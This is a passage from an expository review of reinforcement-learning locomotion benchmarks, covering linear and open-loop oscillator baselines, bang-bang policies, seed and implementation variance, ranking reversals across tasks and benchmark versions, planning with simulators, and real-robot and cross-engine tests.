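Linear policies have also worked on a real robot. *Gait Library Synthesis for Quadruped Robots via Augmented Random Search* (2019) describes several gaits that ARS learned in simulation and that then ran on Stoch 2, a four-legged robot. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains* (Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a linear policy for the same robot that withstood pushes and changes of slope in simulation. This policy only shaped the path of each foot, based on the tilt of the torso and the slope of the ground, and conventional software turned those paths into joint angles and tracked them. A benchmark policy has to set every torque, so this is only partial support for linear policies of that kind.

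A small policy can also be hard to find. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, PPO and SAC often failed to find a good linear policy where random search found one. Not all gradient methods have this weakness, since Rajeswaran and colleagues had trained linear policies with natural gradients. The search is also much harder for some bodies than for others. ARS passed its HalfCheetah threshold in about one day of simulated time, but for the Humanoid it needed 142,600 episodes, or up to 25 simulated days. I would call Swimmer and HalfCheetah easy, at least up to the thresholds that ARS passed. It is harder to call the Humanoid easy, or Walker2d, where four out of five seeds failed.

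The score may be informative about a policy even if the task is easy, because how well the policy walks does not depend on whether a simpler one can match its score. The push tests are better evidence against the score as a measure of competence, because they show directly that policies with similar returns can differ in robustness.

These results weaken claims about algorithms more. A return of 4,000 on HalfCheetah, for instance, is weak evidence that a new method is good, since random search can reach it with a linear policy. Random search is not a strong method in general. On a linear quadratic problem with three state variables, Mania and colleagues found that it needed orders of magnitude more data than fitting a model of the dynamics and computing the controller from that model. They recommend such problems as benchmarks partly because the best possible score is known, whereas nobody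 knows the highest possible return on the MuJoCo tasks.

The linear results are not evidence for Recht's further suggestion that the benchmarks reward exploiting MuJoCo's approximations. They show that a high-scoring policy can be simple, but not whether it exploits those approximations. A linear policy can provide strong feedback from foot speed to ankle torque, which might be enough for either a foot-tapping exploit or an ordinary trot. Mania and colleagues make the weaker claim that one algorithm might be exploiting particularities of the simulator, and they give this as a reason not to rank algorithms on simulated results alone.

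SAC's return of 11,500 on HalfCheetah is well above what any of the linear policies achieved, which suggests that SAC found something random search had missed. By the distance formula, that cheetah averaged at least 11.5 metres per second for 50 seconds, faster than the average speed of the men's 100-metre world record. A comparison with linear policies can't show whether the extra speed came from better running or from errors in the physics engine.

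## Controllers without feedback and controllers that only switch between extremes

A linear policy is simple, but it still reads every sensor and can set each motor to any torque in its range. One group has since tested controllers that ignore the state of the body, and another has tested policies that can only apply full torque in one direction or the other. Both kinds earned competitive returns on standard tasks.

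### A controller made of sine waves

Engineers call a controller that plays a fixed motion without reading its sensors an open-loop controller. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built one from oscillators, because animals also walk and swim rhythmically. At time t, the controller asks joint i for the angle

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ · sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ.

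The amplitude aᵢ sets how far the joint swings, and the offset bᵢ sets the angle it swings around. The phase shift φᵢ sets how far ahead of the other joints this one is, so joints with equal shifts move in step. The phase θᵢ drives the oscillation and grows at a rate ω_swing while the sine is positive and ω_stance otherwise. Swing is the part of a stride when the foot is in the air, and stance is the part when it is on the ground. With two rates, a leg can swing forward quickly and push back slowly. All joints share the same two rates.

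HalfCheetah's six joints need 19 parameters, compared with 102 for a linear policy. The 19 are six amplitudes, six offsets, two rates and five phase shifts, since the other phase shift is zero by convention.

The simulated motors take torques and not angles, so a standard component called a PD (proportional-derivative) controller does the conversion:

torque = k_p · (desired angle − actual angle) − k_d · (joint speed).

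The PD controller acts like a damped spring that pulls each joint towards the desired angle. It measures the joint, so the system has some feedback, but the oscillators have no information about the body as a whole, such as its height, tilt or speed. Raffin and colleagues count the PD controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually accept position commands. That is reasonable for a robot, but on the MuJoCo tasks the rival algorithms had to set torques directly, without this help.

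Raffin and colleagues found the numbers with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. It draws 30 settings from a normal distribution, tries each in the simulator, and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings with the highest returns. Like random search, it uses only the return of a whole episode.

### Returns without sensing

The next table shows average returns over ten seeds. Every method had one million simulator steps, except that the oscillators had three million in the last column.

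| Task | SAC | PPO | ARS | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |

Raffin and colleagues conclude that the oscillators perform about as well as PPO but fall short of SAC's best results. They report the same PPO figure and margin of error for Hopper and Walker2d, so one of the two may be a copying error. On average, the oscillators have 7 times fewer parameters than ARS, 800 times fewer than PPO and 27,000 times fewer than SAC. Training on HalfCheetah took two minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 80 minutes for SAC.

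The survival bonus makes some of these results less impressive than they look. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d the bonus is 1 per step, so standing still for a whole episode earns 1,000. If the oscillator-driven Ant stayed up throughout, only 235 of its 1,235 came from moving forward, net of the effort penalty. That could be as little as 12 metres in 50 seconds. PPO's 796 on Ant is less than a motionless Ant would earn, so matching PPO there means little. The triple-budget results are more convincing, because no body can earn 2,000 on these three tasks without moving forward.

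HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no survival bonus, and the oscillators beat PPO on both. A return of 2,400 on HalfCheetah requires travelling at least 120 metres in 50 seconds. Raffin and colleagues also tried simpler versions of the controller. With one rate and no phase shifts, all six of the cheetah's joints follow a single sine wave, differing only in amplitude, direction and offset. This version has 13 parameters and still scored 2,221. On Swimmer, the controller needs the phase shifts. Without them, its return drops from 356 to below zero, which means the body drifts backwards. On Hopper, it needs separate rates for swing and stance.

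Comparing parameter counts unfairly favors the oscillators, however, because their designers built in the rhythm that a neural network has to learn. The small number of parameters shows that the solution is simple once someone has supplied the right form, and Raffin and colleagues present the result as a case for using such prior knowledge.

### How much feedback the tasks require

Open-loop control can be expected to do well on these benchmarks because the standard tasks have no disturbances and the physics engine always computes the same motion from the same starting state and commands. Replaying a good policy's recorded commands from the same starting state would produce the same return without any sensors. Feedback is necessary only because the starting pose varies slightly between episodes. If a gait is unstable, that small difference grows until the recorded commands no longer suit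 the body's position.

The oscillators repeat one short cycle and still work from the varying starts, so the mechanics of the body, together with the spring-like joints, must be correcting small errors. This is easy to believe for Swimmer, which cannot fall, and for HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early. Raffin and colleagues had not expected it for Hopper and Walker2d, where balance might seem to require feedback.

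An open-loop controller's score is a baseline for interpreting other scores on the same task. If fixed sine waves score 4,003 on HalfCheetah, a return of 4,000 from a policy with 17 sensor readings is no evidence that the policy uses them well. On Swimmer, the open-loop score is higher than every other score in the table, so the task hardly tests feedback.

Returns above the oscillators' floor may not come entirely from feedback. SAC's extra 6,500 on HalfCheetah might come from reacting to the state of the body, from a better waveform than a sine, or from direct access to the torques. Replaying SAC's commands from slightly different starting poses would help to separate these explanations. If the return held up, that would mean the policy had found a good rhythm and hardly needed its sensors. Raffin and colleagues did not include the Humanoid, so their results do not establish a floor for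 it. A fixed rhythm seems most likely to fail on that body, because it has a higher centre of mass and can fall in any direction.

### SAC and the unnecessary sensor

Raffin and colleagues then interfered with the first sensor in each task's list of readings, which for HalfCheetah is the height of the body. They either added random noise to the reading or fixed it at zero or five. SAC's return fell rapidly, while PPO and ARS lost less. The oscillators were unaffected because they do not read the sensor.

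When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on that sensor, it learned to disregard the reading and performed well despite the noise. Good performance therefore doesn't require the reading, even though ordinary SAC relied on it heavily. The standard task doesn't discourage this reliance, because a simulated sensor is always exact and relying on it doesn't reduce the reward. Jakobi had found the same weakness in evolved robot controllers, and varying the unreliable quantity during training fixes it in both cases.

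The oscillators lost return when Raffin and colleagues pushed the bodies with a force of 5 newtons in a random direction about 50 times per episode. By the definition of control competence used here, they are poor controllers because they cannot detect a push or recover from a fall. Raffin and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining a fixed rhythm with feedback. A controller with little competence can thus earn a return similar to that of a well-known learning algorithm.

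### A trial on an elastic quadruped

The group also ran both kinds of controller on a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with eight joints. A spring connects each motor to the part of the leg it moves. The controllers learned in a PyBullet simulation that modeled the springs but not the motor dynamics. The reward was the distance covered in five seconds, and each method trained for a million steps.

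This comparison is fairer than the one on the MuJoCo tasks, because SAC and the oscillators both commanded joint positions. SAC also received joint angles and speeds 60 times a second. Neither method used domain randomisation or a reward designed to help transfer. Raffin and colleagues then tested the controllers on the robot for ten episodes.

| Controller | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) | Share of speed kept |
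|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Oscillators | 0.55 | 0.36 | 65% |

The SAC policy moved at about 0.8 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot. The oscillators moved at 0.55 metres per second in simulation and 0.36 on the real robot, which was also the fastest walk anyone had recorded on it. Choosing between the two by simulated speed would have favoured the SAC policy, even though it barely moves in reality.

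Raffin and colleagues attribute the failure to SAC's commands, which changed direction at high frequency. A real motor responds too slowly to follow such commands, which make its motion jerky and can damage it. The simulation did not model motor dynamics, so it did not penalise them. SAC therefore seems to have exploited the simulator, and here the missing physics can be identified, which Recht could not do for MuJoCo. This is still an inference, because the group did not add motor dynamics to the simulation to see whether SAC's advantage disappeared. The oscillators probably could not have exploited the same omission, since a slow sine wave is smooth whatever its parameters.

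The trial fits the statistical argument about selection, since SAC, the more flexible search, produced the policy with the larger error. The simulator overstated SAC's speed by 0.77 metres per second and the oscillators' by 0.19.

The margins of error are 0.01 to 0.03 metres per second, so ten episodes are enough to show that these two controllers differ. They do not show how another SAC seed would have done, and a different robot with stiffer joints or faster motors might have given another result. Most importantly, Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the measures that roboticists normally use to make transfer work. The trial is therefore evidence against inferring real speed from a plain simulated return, but not evidence that SAC cannot control this robot.

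### Policies that only use full force

High-frequency switching is common in learned policies, and Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) investigated how much benchmark performance depends on finer control in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* A bang-bang controller always applies the maximum command in one direction or the other. Policies usually draw each command from a normal distribution, so they can choose any value between -1 and 1. Seyde and colleagues replaced this distribution with a coin toss for each motor, weighted according to the sensor readings, so the only possible commands were -1 and 1. A body with six motors then has 64 possible commands.

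They tested this change in four algorithms: PPO, SAC, MPO (Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation) and DreamerV2, which learns from camera images. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection built on MuJoCo, and included a running cheetah, a walking humanoid, a dog and a quadruped. The bang-bang policies generally did as well as the ordinary ones. They did worse mostly on tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, where a penalty on effort lowers the return if the controller keeps pushing at full force once the pole is upright.

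Seyde and colleagues counted the commands that ordinary trained MPO policies gave over an episode and found that most of those for the walker and the quadruped were near -1 or 1. They also trained bang-bang policies to imitate ordinary ones. The imitating policies did surprisingly well on every task but the humanoid, so most of the intermediate commands in the original policies contributed little to the return.

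### Why weak penalties favour extreme commands

Optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing commands to maximise a total reward, explains this behaviour. Seyde and colleagues start from a body whose state x changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where the command u must lie between -1 and 1. The aim is to maximise the total over time of r(x) − c(u), the reward for the state minus a cost for the command. Let p stand for the amount of future reward that a small change in the state would bring. Pontryagin's maximum principle then implies that the best command at each moment maximises

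λu − c(u), with λ = pᵀg(x).

λ is the benefit of a little more torque right now. If there is no penalty on commands, the expression is a straight line in u, so its maximum is at an end of the range. The best command is 1 when λ is positive and -1 when it is negative. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the command, the best command is either full force or zero.

Most benchmarks that penalize effort use a squared penalty, c(u) = wu². The best command is then u = λ/(2w), clipped to the range [-1, 1]. If λ is 0.5, a weight of 1 gives a best command of 0.25. HalfCheetah's weight of 0.1 gives 2.5, which is out of range, so the best command is 1. Reducing the weight therefore makes the best command reach a limit more often.

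HalfCheetah's penalty for large actions is at most 600, less than 6% of SAC's return of 10,538. The cheetah recovers the full penalty if running at full force makes it 0.6 metres per second faster. Hopper's standard penalty weight is 0.001, a hundredth of HalfCheetah's. Several of the DeepMind tasks, including the cheetah and the quadruped, have no such penalty.

The theory describes the optimal command in continuous time, whereas a learned policy acts in discrete steps and need not be optimal. The counts of actual commands suggest that the theory is still a good enough approximation. They also show that extreme commands need not involve an error in the physics engine, because the reward barely penalizes force and the policies respond as the theory predicts.

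### Motors, gears and the limits of simulated stress tests

On a real machine, such commands strain the motors and gears in ways that the benchmark leaves out. An electric motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings to the square of the current. A motor that alternates between full force forwards and backwards may produce no net motion, but it heats up as much as one that pushes at full force constantly in one direction. Gears have a little play between their teeth, and each reversal makes the teeth cross that gap and strike the other side.

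In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) cut the power consumption of a real quadrotor drone by almost 80% by training its policy to give smoother commands. This gives an idea of how much power jerky commands can waste, but the figure may not carry over to walking robots, which use legs instead of propellers.

Stress tests in simulation did not expose the problem when Seyde and colleagues ran them. They delayed the sensor readings by six steps, added noise, froze or dropped some readings, and let the walker's policy act only a fifth as often. Bang-bang policies coped about as well as ordinary ones, probably because a heavy body responds slowly and averages out rapid changes in force. This is a real form of robustness, but the simulated motors and gears cannot overheat or wear out, so a policy can pass all of these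 tests and still damage a real robot.

### Penalties and filters

One could reply that engineers know how to prevent violent commands. They can raise the penalty on effort, penalize the difference between successive commands, or apply a low-pass filter, which averages each command with those just before it. On this view, if a policy trained without these measures shakes the robot, the fault lies with the set-up and not with reinforcement learning.

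The reply is largely right, and it limits what one can conclude from SAC's 0.04 metres per second. Seyde and colleagues confirmed that penalizing effort and changes in command makes a quadruped's commands smaller and smoother. But the penalties made the policies only slightly more robust and lowered the quadruped's return under the original reward. When reward was rare, penalties could prevent learning. On versions of the cart and walker tasks that rewarded only near-success, ordinary policies learned to save effort by doing little and never found the reward. Bang-bang policies solved those tasks because they could not save effort and so kept exploring. A filter delays the response to a stumble because it averages over past commands.

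Researchers still face this trade-off. *Athena-WBC* (2026), which trains a humanoid to imitate recorded human movements, found that smoothness penalties in the reward made the imitation less accurate, but that training for accuracy alone did not produce deployable control. Some recent papers on the standard tasks, such as *DAMPER* (2026) and *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026), report a measure of smoothness along with the return.

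If the reply is right that penalties are what make a policy deployable, then a return earned under a very weak penalty is not evidence that the policy is deployable. Strengthening the penalty changes the task, so the new scores can't be compared with the old ones, and a policy that leads under a weak penalty may not lead under a strong one. On a robot, an engineer could set the penalty's weight from the motors' heat limits and the wear on the gears, but Hopper and HalfCheetah have no physical motors to take these figures from.

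## Comparisons of learning algorithms across tasks, seeds and benchmark versions

A difference in return between two learning algorithms often doesn't reappear in new training runs, in another programmer's code or on closely related tasks. Unless it does, the scores can't help anyone choose an algorithm. This weakens the argument that the benchmarks show which learning methods are better even if high-scoring policies may fail on a robot.

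### Seeds and code

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained HalfCheetah policies with TRPO ten times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the group averages differed so much that they looked like results from two different algorithms (t-test, p = 0.0016). That p-value calls for some caution, because ten runs can be split into two fives in 126 ways and a few of those splits will look extreme by chance. Still, the spread between runs is large. Five HalfCheetah runs of DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), an older method that learns from stored experience as SAC does, gave a mean return of 5,037 with a 95% confidence interval from 3,664 to 6,574.

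The choice of code mattered too. With the same network and settings, three published versions of TRPO produced these average returns over five seeds:

| Version of TRPO | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

A new method with a HalfCheetah return of 1,500 would beat two of these TRPO implementations but not the one by TRPO's inventors. The choice of baseline code could therefore determine whether a paper reports an improvement. Network size also affects returns. With other settings unchanged, PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah with two layers of 64 units and -1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units.

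### Error bars for a handful of runs

Henderson and colleagues recommended more runs and significance tests. Four years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that three to ten runs per task were still normal, mainly because runs take a lot of computation. The paper proposed ways to learn more from a small number of runs.

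Their first tool is a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap. A program draws runs with replacement from each task, as many as the researcher has for that task, and then computes the overall score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. In their checks, this worked well with ten runs per task, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

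They also recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) as the overall score. One rescales the scores so that tasks are comparable, pools all runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. If eight runs score 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 3, the IQM is 0.55, while the mean is 0.75, which is higher than seven of the eight runs.

The IQM ignores the worst quarter of runs, which is a drawback for locomotion. An algorithm whose simulated robot falls over in those runs can get the same IQM as one whose robot walks passably in them, and someone who wants a walking robot would care about the difference. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which show the failures by plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value.

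When Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to nine algorithms on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks, most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten. They concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious. They also found that some papers on an Atari benchmark reported the best score reached at any point in training, while others reported the score at the end. Reporting the best score is also an instance of the optimizer's curse, within a single training run. Because of this difference in reporting, the algorithm CURL had appeared better than DER, although Agarwal and colleagues' own runs strongly favoured DER.

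Some researchers have since adopted these methods. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) reports the interquartile mean, performance profiles and the probability of each rank, and several later comparisons use 20 to 50 runs. These practices make it easier to tell whether a result would hold with new seeds on the same tasks, but not whether it would hold on other tasks.

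### Reversed rankings

Henderson and colleagues also compared DDPG, TRPO, PPO and ACKTR on four of the standard bodies. ACKTR approximates the natural gradient. The table gives mean returns over five seeds.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 3,043 | 1,255 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,715 | 2,965 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 2,926 | 3,072 |
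| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 107 | 214 |

(TRPO's 1,255 on HalfCheetah matches none of the three figures in the earlier table, although both tables use results from the same paper.)

The ranking of the algorithms on HalfCheetah is the exact reverse of their ranking on each of the other three tasks, so the rank correlation is -1. Some algorithms with adjacent ranks might swap places with more seeds, but the confidence intervals for DDPG and TRPO do not overlap on any of the four tasks.

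Averaging returns over tasks doesn't help to rank the algorithms. PPO would come first with 2,198 and TRPO last with 1,876, even though TRPO leads on three of the four tasks. The algorithms' returns differ by thousands on HalfCheetah but by less than 200 on Swimmer, so HalfCheetah largely determines the ranking.

Henderson and colleagues attribute DDPG's reversal to differences in how stable the simulated bodies are. DDPG explores by adding noise to its commands, which does little harm to a cheetah that cannot fall but topples a hopper. On Hopper, DDPG learned only to stay up and collect the survival bonus. If this explanation is right, HalfCheetah and Hopper test different abilities, and reporting only one of them can favour almost any method.

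On Swimmer, three of the four algorithms score below 130, which is roughly what a body earns by curling up and flailing without swimming properly. In the comparison by Rajeswaran and colleagues, linear policies easily beat a neural network that scored 131 on Swimmer. That network may have been flailing too, in which case the result is little evidence of how linear policies compare with a network that swims.

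### Two Hoppers

HalfCheetah and Swimmer are arguably different enough problems that no one method should be expected to win on both. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) therefore compares two versions of the same problem, the one-legged Hopper in OpenAI Gym and the one in the DeepMind Control Suite. Both are simulated in MuJoCo and reward hopping forward. The paper proposes, as a minimal requirement for a benchmark, that an algorithm that does well on it should also do well on other tasks with a similar objective. Voelcker and colleagues trained a new policy on each version, so they tested whether the algorithm carries over rather than whether a trained policy does.

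The versions differ in three main ways. DeepMind's Hopper has an extra joint in its torso. Its reward lies between 0 and 1 per step and its episodes last 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return is 1,000. Its episodes also continue after a fall, and a fallen Hopper gets no reward until it gets up.

Three of the algorithms learn from reward. SAC learns directly from experience. MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization) also learns a model of the physics and trains its policy partly on the model's predictions. ALM (Aligned Latent Models) jointly learns a policy, a model and a compressed description of the state. Both MBPO and ALM use SAC as a component. Voelcker and colleagues added a Gym Hopper whose episodes continue after a fall, to test whether early termination explained any difference. They used 30 seeds.

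| Algorithm | Gym | Gym without early termination | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | solves the task | about the same | struggles |
| ALM | matches or beats SAC | about the same | earns nothing |
| MBPO | matches or beats SAC | struggles | earns nothing |

Adding a learned model to SAC appears harmless or helpful on Gym's Hopper but disastrous on DeepMind's. Early termination explains part of MBPO's poor performance there but not ALM's, so the extra joint or the form of the reward must also matter, though the experiment does not separate their effects.

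The fourth algorithm, DIAYN (Diversity Is All You Need), uses no reward from the task. It learns a set of "skills" and rewards each one for being easy to tell apart from the others. In the original work, on Gym's Hopper, the skills were varied, dynamic movements. When Voelcker and colleagues ran their own version of DIAYN on DeepMind's Hopper, it learned 20 skills. Of the eight they show, nearly all are static poses that the body reaches within 100 steps and then holds. Poses are easy to tell apart, and without early termination a body can lie on the floor in many different ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the pictures come from a single run and the body had changed along with the termination rule. Still, the rule about when episodes end, which a reader would take for a technicality, plausibly produced part of the result credited to the algorithm.

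Voelcker and colleagues contrast their result with ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark. When Recht and others built a new test set for it, the relative order of the methods held up. The locomotion tasks would need to pass a similar check before a lead on one of them could be treated as a lead in general.

One objection is that all four algorithms were originally tested on Gym and kept their published settings on the new task. Moderate tuning did not fix the failures of MBPO or ALM, though a longer search might have. The failure also doesn't extend to every algorithm that learns a model, since TD-MPC2 does well on DeepMind's Hopper, according to its developers. Voelcker and colleagues cite that result but did not run TD-MPC2 themselves. Testing four algorithms on one simulated body can't show how often rankings fail to carry over between versions of a benchmark, but it does show that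 a claim of success on Hopper needs to specify the version.

### Does PPO work for the reasons its theory gives?

A good theory of why an algorithm succeeds could make up for unreliable rankings by letting us predict where else it should succeed. For policy gradient methods, the theory is that each update moves the policy's weights in a direction that raises the expected return. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) checked this for PPO and TRPO in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*.

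Standard implementations estimate the gradient from about 2,000 simulator steps. Ilyas and colleagues compared this estimate with a nearly exact gradient computed from ten million steps, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was low, especially for the Humanoid compared with simpler bodies. It fell as training went on and was sometimes zero or negative, although returns rose.

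An estimate with a low similarity can still contain information about which direction increases return. The Humanoid policies had nearly 30,000 weights, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.006, positive or negative, so a similarity of 0.1 would be well above chance.

Two other findings are harder to dismiss. Both algorithms train a second network to predict future reward, with the aim of making the gradient estimates less noisy. On Walker2d its predictions were off by about 50%, and it reduced the noise much less than accurate predictions would have. Yet policies trained without it had returns almost ten times lower. The other finding concerns PPO, which maximizes a simpler substitute for the return, called a surrogate objective. Late in training on the Humanoid, following the surrogate led towards lower returns, even when Ilyas and colleagues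 used a million steps to estimate it.

A high return for PPO is therefore evidence that the whole program, including its network sizes and many small coding choices, works on that task. It is much weaker evidence for the idea PPO is named after. This fits the differences that Henderson and colleagues found between versions of TRPO, which all implement the same idea.

### Planning with the simulator

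A more radical criticism is that the tasks test optimisers and have little to do with learning. A benchmark supplies a reward formula and a program that computes the next state, and the problem is to find commands that produce a high total reward. If the program is available, one can search for good commands directly.

Predictive sampling does this in about the simplest way possible. Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, describe it as part of a planning tool built on MuJoCo. The planner keeps a short plan for the next stretch of time, stored as a few points on a curve for each motor, and repeats three steps:

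1. Make N − 1 copies of the plan and add random noise to each.
2. Simulate the original and all the copies from the body's current state.
3. Keep the one with the lowest cost.

Meanwhile, the body carries out the start of the current plan. The method needs no neural network, training phase or gradient, but it depends on a fast simulator. MuJoCo can simulate a humanoid 4,000 times faster than real time on one processor thread, enough to try 8,000 half-second plans every second. Howell and colleagues meant the method mostly as a teaching example and found it "surprisingly competitive" with planners that use derivatives. Those colleagues include Erez and Tassa, who had worked on the 2012 planner for which the Humanoid was designed.

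A person who only wants to control a simulated body in MuJoCo may not need a learned policy. The learning problem may still be hard, because a planner can test every command in advance on an exact copy of the world, while a learner has to use trial and error. Howell and colleagues compared predictive sampling with other planners, so "competitive" is not a claim about PPO or SAC. Planning does show that the benchmark rules out the most direct solution, and the only good reason to rule it out is that the simulator stands in for a world nobody can copy.

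Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, argue that researchers often use this justification without accepting its restrictions. If the simulator represents a deployed machine that learns as it works, the algorithm should get one copy of it, with no jumps to chosen states, and the reward lost while learning should count. Many popular algorithms instead learn from dozens or hundreds of copies at once. When Vandergrift and colleagues cut one of these, PQN, from 128 copies to one on a small video game, it became much slower. They also object to tuning, because a researcher can discard a disastrous trial in a simulator but not in a water treatment plant. If the aim is to solve the simulator itself, all of these shortcuts are legitimate, as is planning. Which algorithm is better depends on whether the aim is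 to solve the simulator or to represent a deployed machine, and papers often don't specify which.

### Learning to walk on the robot itself

The best argument for the benchmarks is that PPO and SAC, which researchers developed largely on simulated tasks of this kind, both went on to produce policies that walk on real robots. Some of these policies were trained directly on the robot. Tuomas Haarnoja, who led the work on SAC, and his colleagues did this with a four-legged robot in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and Laura Smith and colleagues cut the training time to 20 minutes in *A Walk in the Park* (2022).

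SAC has also learned a gait on a physical robot, where there is no physics engine to exploit. This is strong evidence, at least for SAC, that high MuJoCo scores do not come only from exploiting engine artefacts. In the trial by Raffin and colleagues, a SAC policy trained in simulation barely moved a real quadruped. The two results are compatible, because an algorithm that exploits flaws in a simulator can still find a real gait when it is trained on the robot itself.

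It is less clear that benchmark rank predicted this success. In the comparison by Raffin and colleagues, SAC earned far higher returns than PPO after a million steps on every task but Swimmer. Learning from few steps matters on a real robot, where each step takes time and wears out the machine, and SAC and its relatives are the usual choice there. But engineers who train walking policies in simulation usually choose PPO, because they can gather experience quickly by running thousands of simulated robots at once. The benchmark order was therefore a good guide to choosing an algorithm for learning on a robot, but a bad one for training in simulation. Vandergrift and colleagues also point out that PPO with many parallel simulators and PPO with a single robot differ enough to count as two algorithms, despite sharing a name.

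Roboticists tried PPO and SAC partly because they were famous for their benchmark scores. Few people tried the lower-ranked algorithms on robots, so the successes of PPO and SAC don't show that the others would have done worse. A fair test would train several algorithms from scratch on the same robots.

In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots*, Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018) compared TRPO, PPO, DDPG and Soft Q-learning, the predecessor of SAC, on six tasks. They used three robots, none with legs: an industrial arm, a single motor and a small wheeled base. For two of the tasks they tried 30 random settings of each algorithm, which took about 450 hours of robot time and helps to explain why such comparisons are rare.

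The algorithms ranked differently on different robot tasks, so no single ranking, simulated or real, could have predicted all of the results. This weakens any claim that a benchmark leader is the better method in general. It also means that unstable rankings are not unique to MuJoCo, and that replacing the simulator with hardware would not eliminate them.

Performance depended heavily on the hyperparameter settings, and on the single-motor task they mattered more than the network's random starting weights. But the best settings from one task often worked on the others, even on a different robot. Mahmood and colleagues recommend using these settings as a reasonable default and retuning them for each task when performance matters most.

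## Running the same policy in a different physics engine

Running a trained policy in a second physics engine tests the policy rather than the algorithm that trained it. The test takes minutes on an ordinary computer, while trials on real robots are slow. Roboticists call this a sim-to-sim or cross-engine test, and many run one before they risk damaging a real robot.

The test is worth running because the second engine was not used to choose the winning policy. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first engine, the winner's lead there will on average equal its real lead (1.1 units instead of 5.6 in the example with 100 policies), and the drop estimates how much the first engine inflated the score. In practice, the result also depends on how accurately the tester rebuilt the robot in the second engine, and the two engines' errors may well be related.

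### Setting up the test

The aim is to change the physics engine and nothing else. This is more work than it sounds, because engines use different file formats, units and default settings. The tester has to match:

- the body, including masses, joint limits and friction coefficients;
- the motors, including torque limits and the gains of any PD controller;
- the physics time step and the number of commands per second;
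- the order, units and scaling of the sensor readings;
- the reward and the rule for ending an episode.

The tester then runs the policy, without further training, for perhaps 100 episodes in each engine, and reports the return, the share of episodes completed and the tracking error (the difference between the requested and actual motion). The tester should also run the same test on a policy trained in the second engine.

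Errors in the policy's inputs can look like effects of different physics. If two engines number a humanoid's joints differently, the policy may receive the angle of the right ankle where it expects the left knee, and the humanoid will fall over. A tester can catch this by feeding the same recorded body positions to both engines and checking that the policy receives the same numbers.

Motors are harder to match. Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026), in *Around the World*, trained a policy for a 270-gram quadruped in Isaac Gym, an Nvidia simulator that uses the PhysX engine. They replayed it in MuJoCo and in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's newer simulator, before trying it on the robot. They also moved one real leg through a series of test motions and adjusted the simulated motor until it moved the same way. A motor model without friction or rotor inertia had missed the real joint angles by about 28 degrees,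 while the fitted model, which they used in all three simulators, missed by less than 2 degrees.

### How engines differ on contact and friction

Physics engines all use Newton's laws, but they handle contact differently. Let d be the gap between a foot and the floor, and λ the force that pushes them apart. For perfectly hard surfaces,

d ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, dλ = 0.

The foot never sinks into the floor, and the floor pushes on the foot only when they touch. Friction adds a sideways force of at most μλ, where μ is the friction coefficient and λ is the normal force, and the foot slides only when friction reaches that limit. Forces that meet all these conditions at several contacts at once are very hard to compute, so engines approximate them.

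MuJoCo's documentation describes a different formulation, a convex optimisation problem that is much easier to solve. It allows soft contacts, so a foot can sink slightly into the floor. The foot can also creep sideways under a load that real friction would hold.

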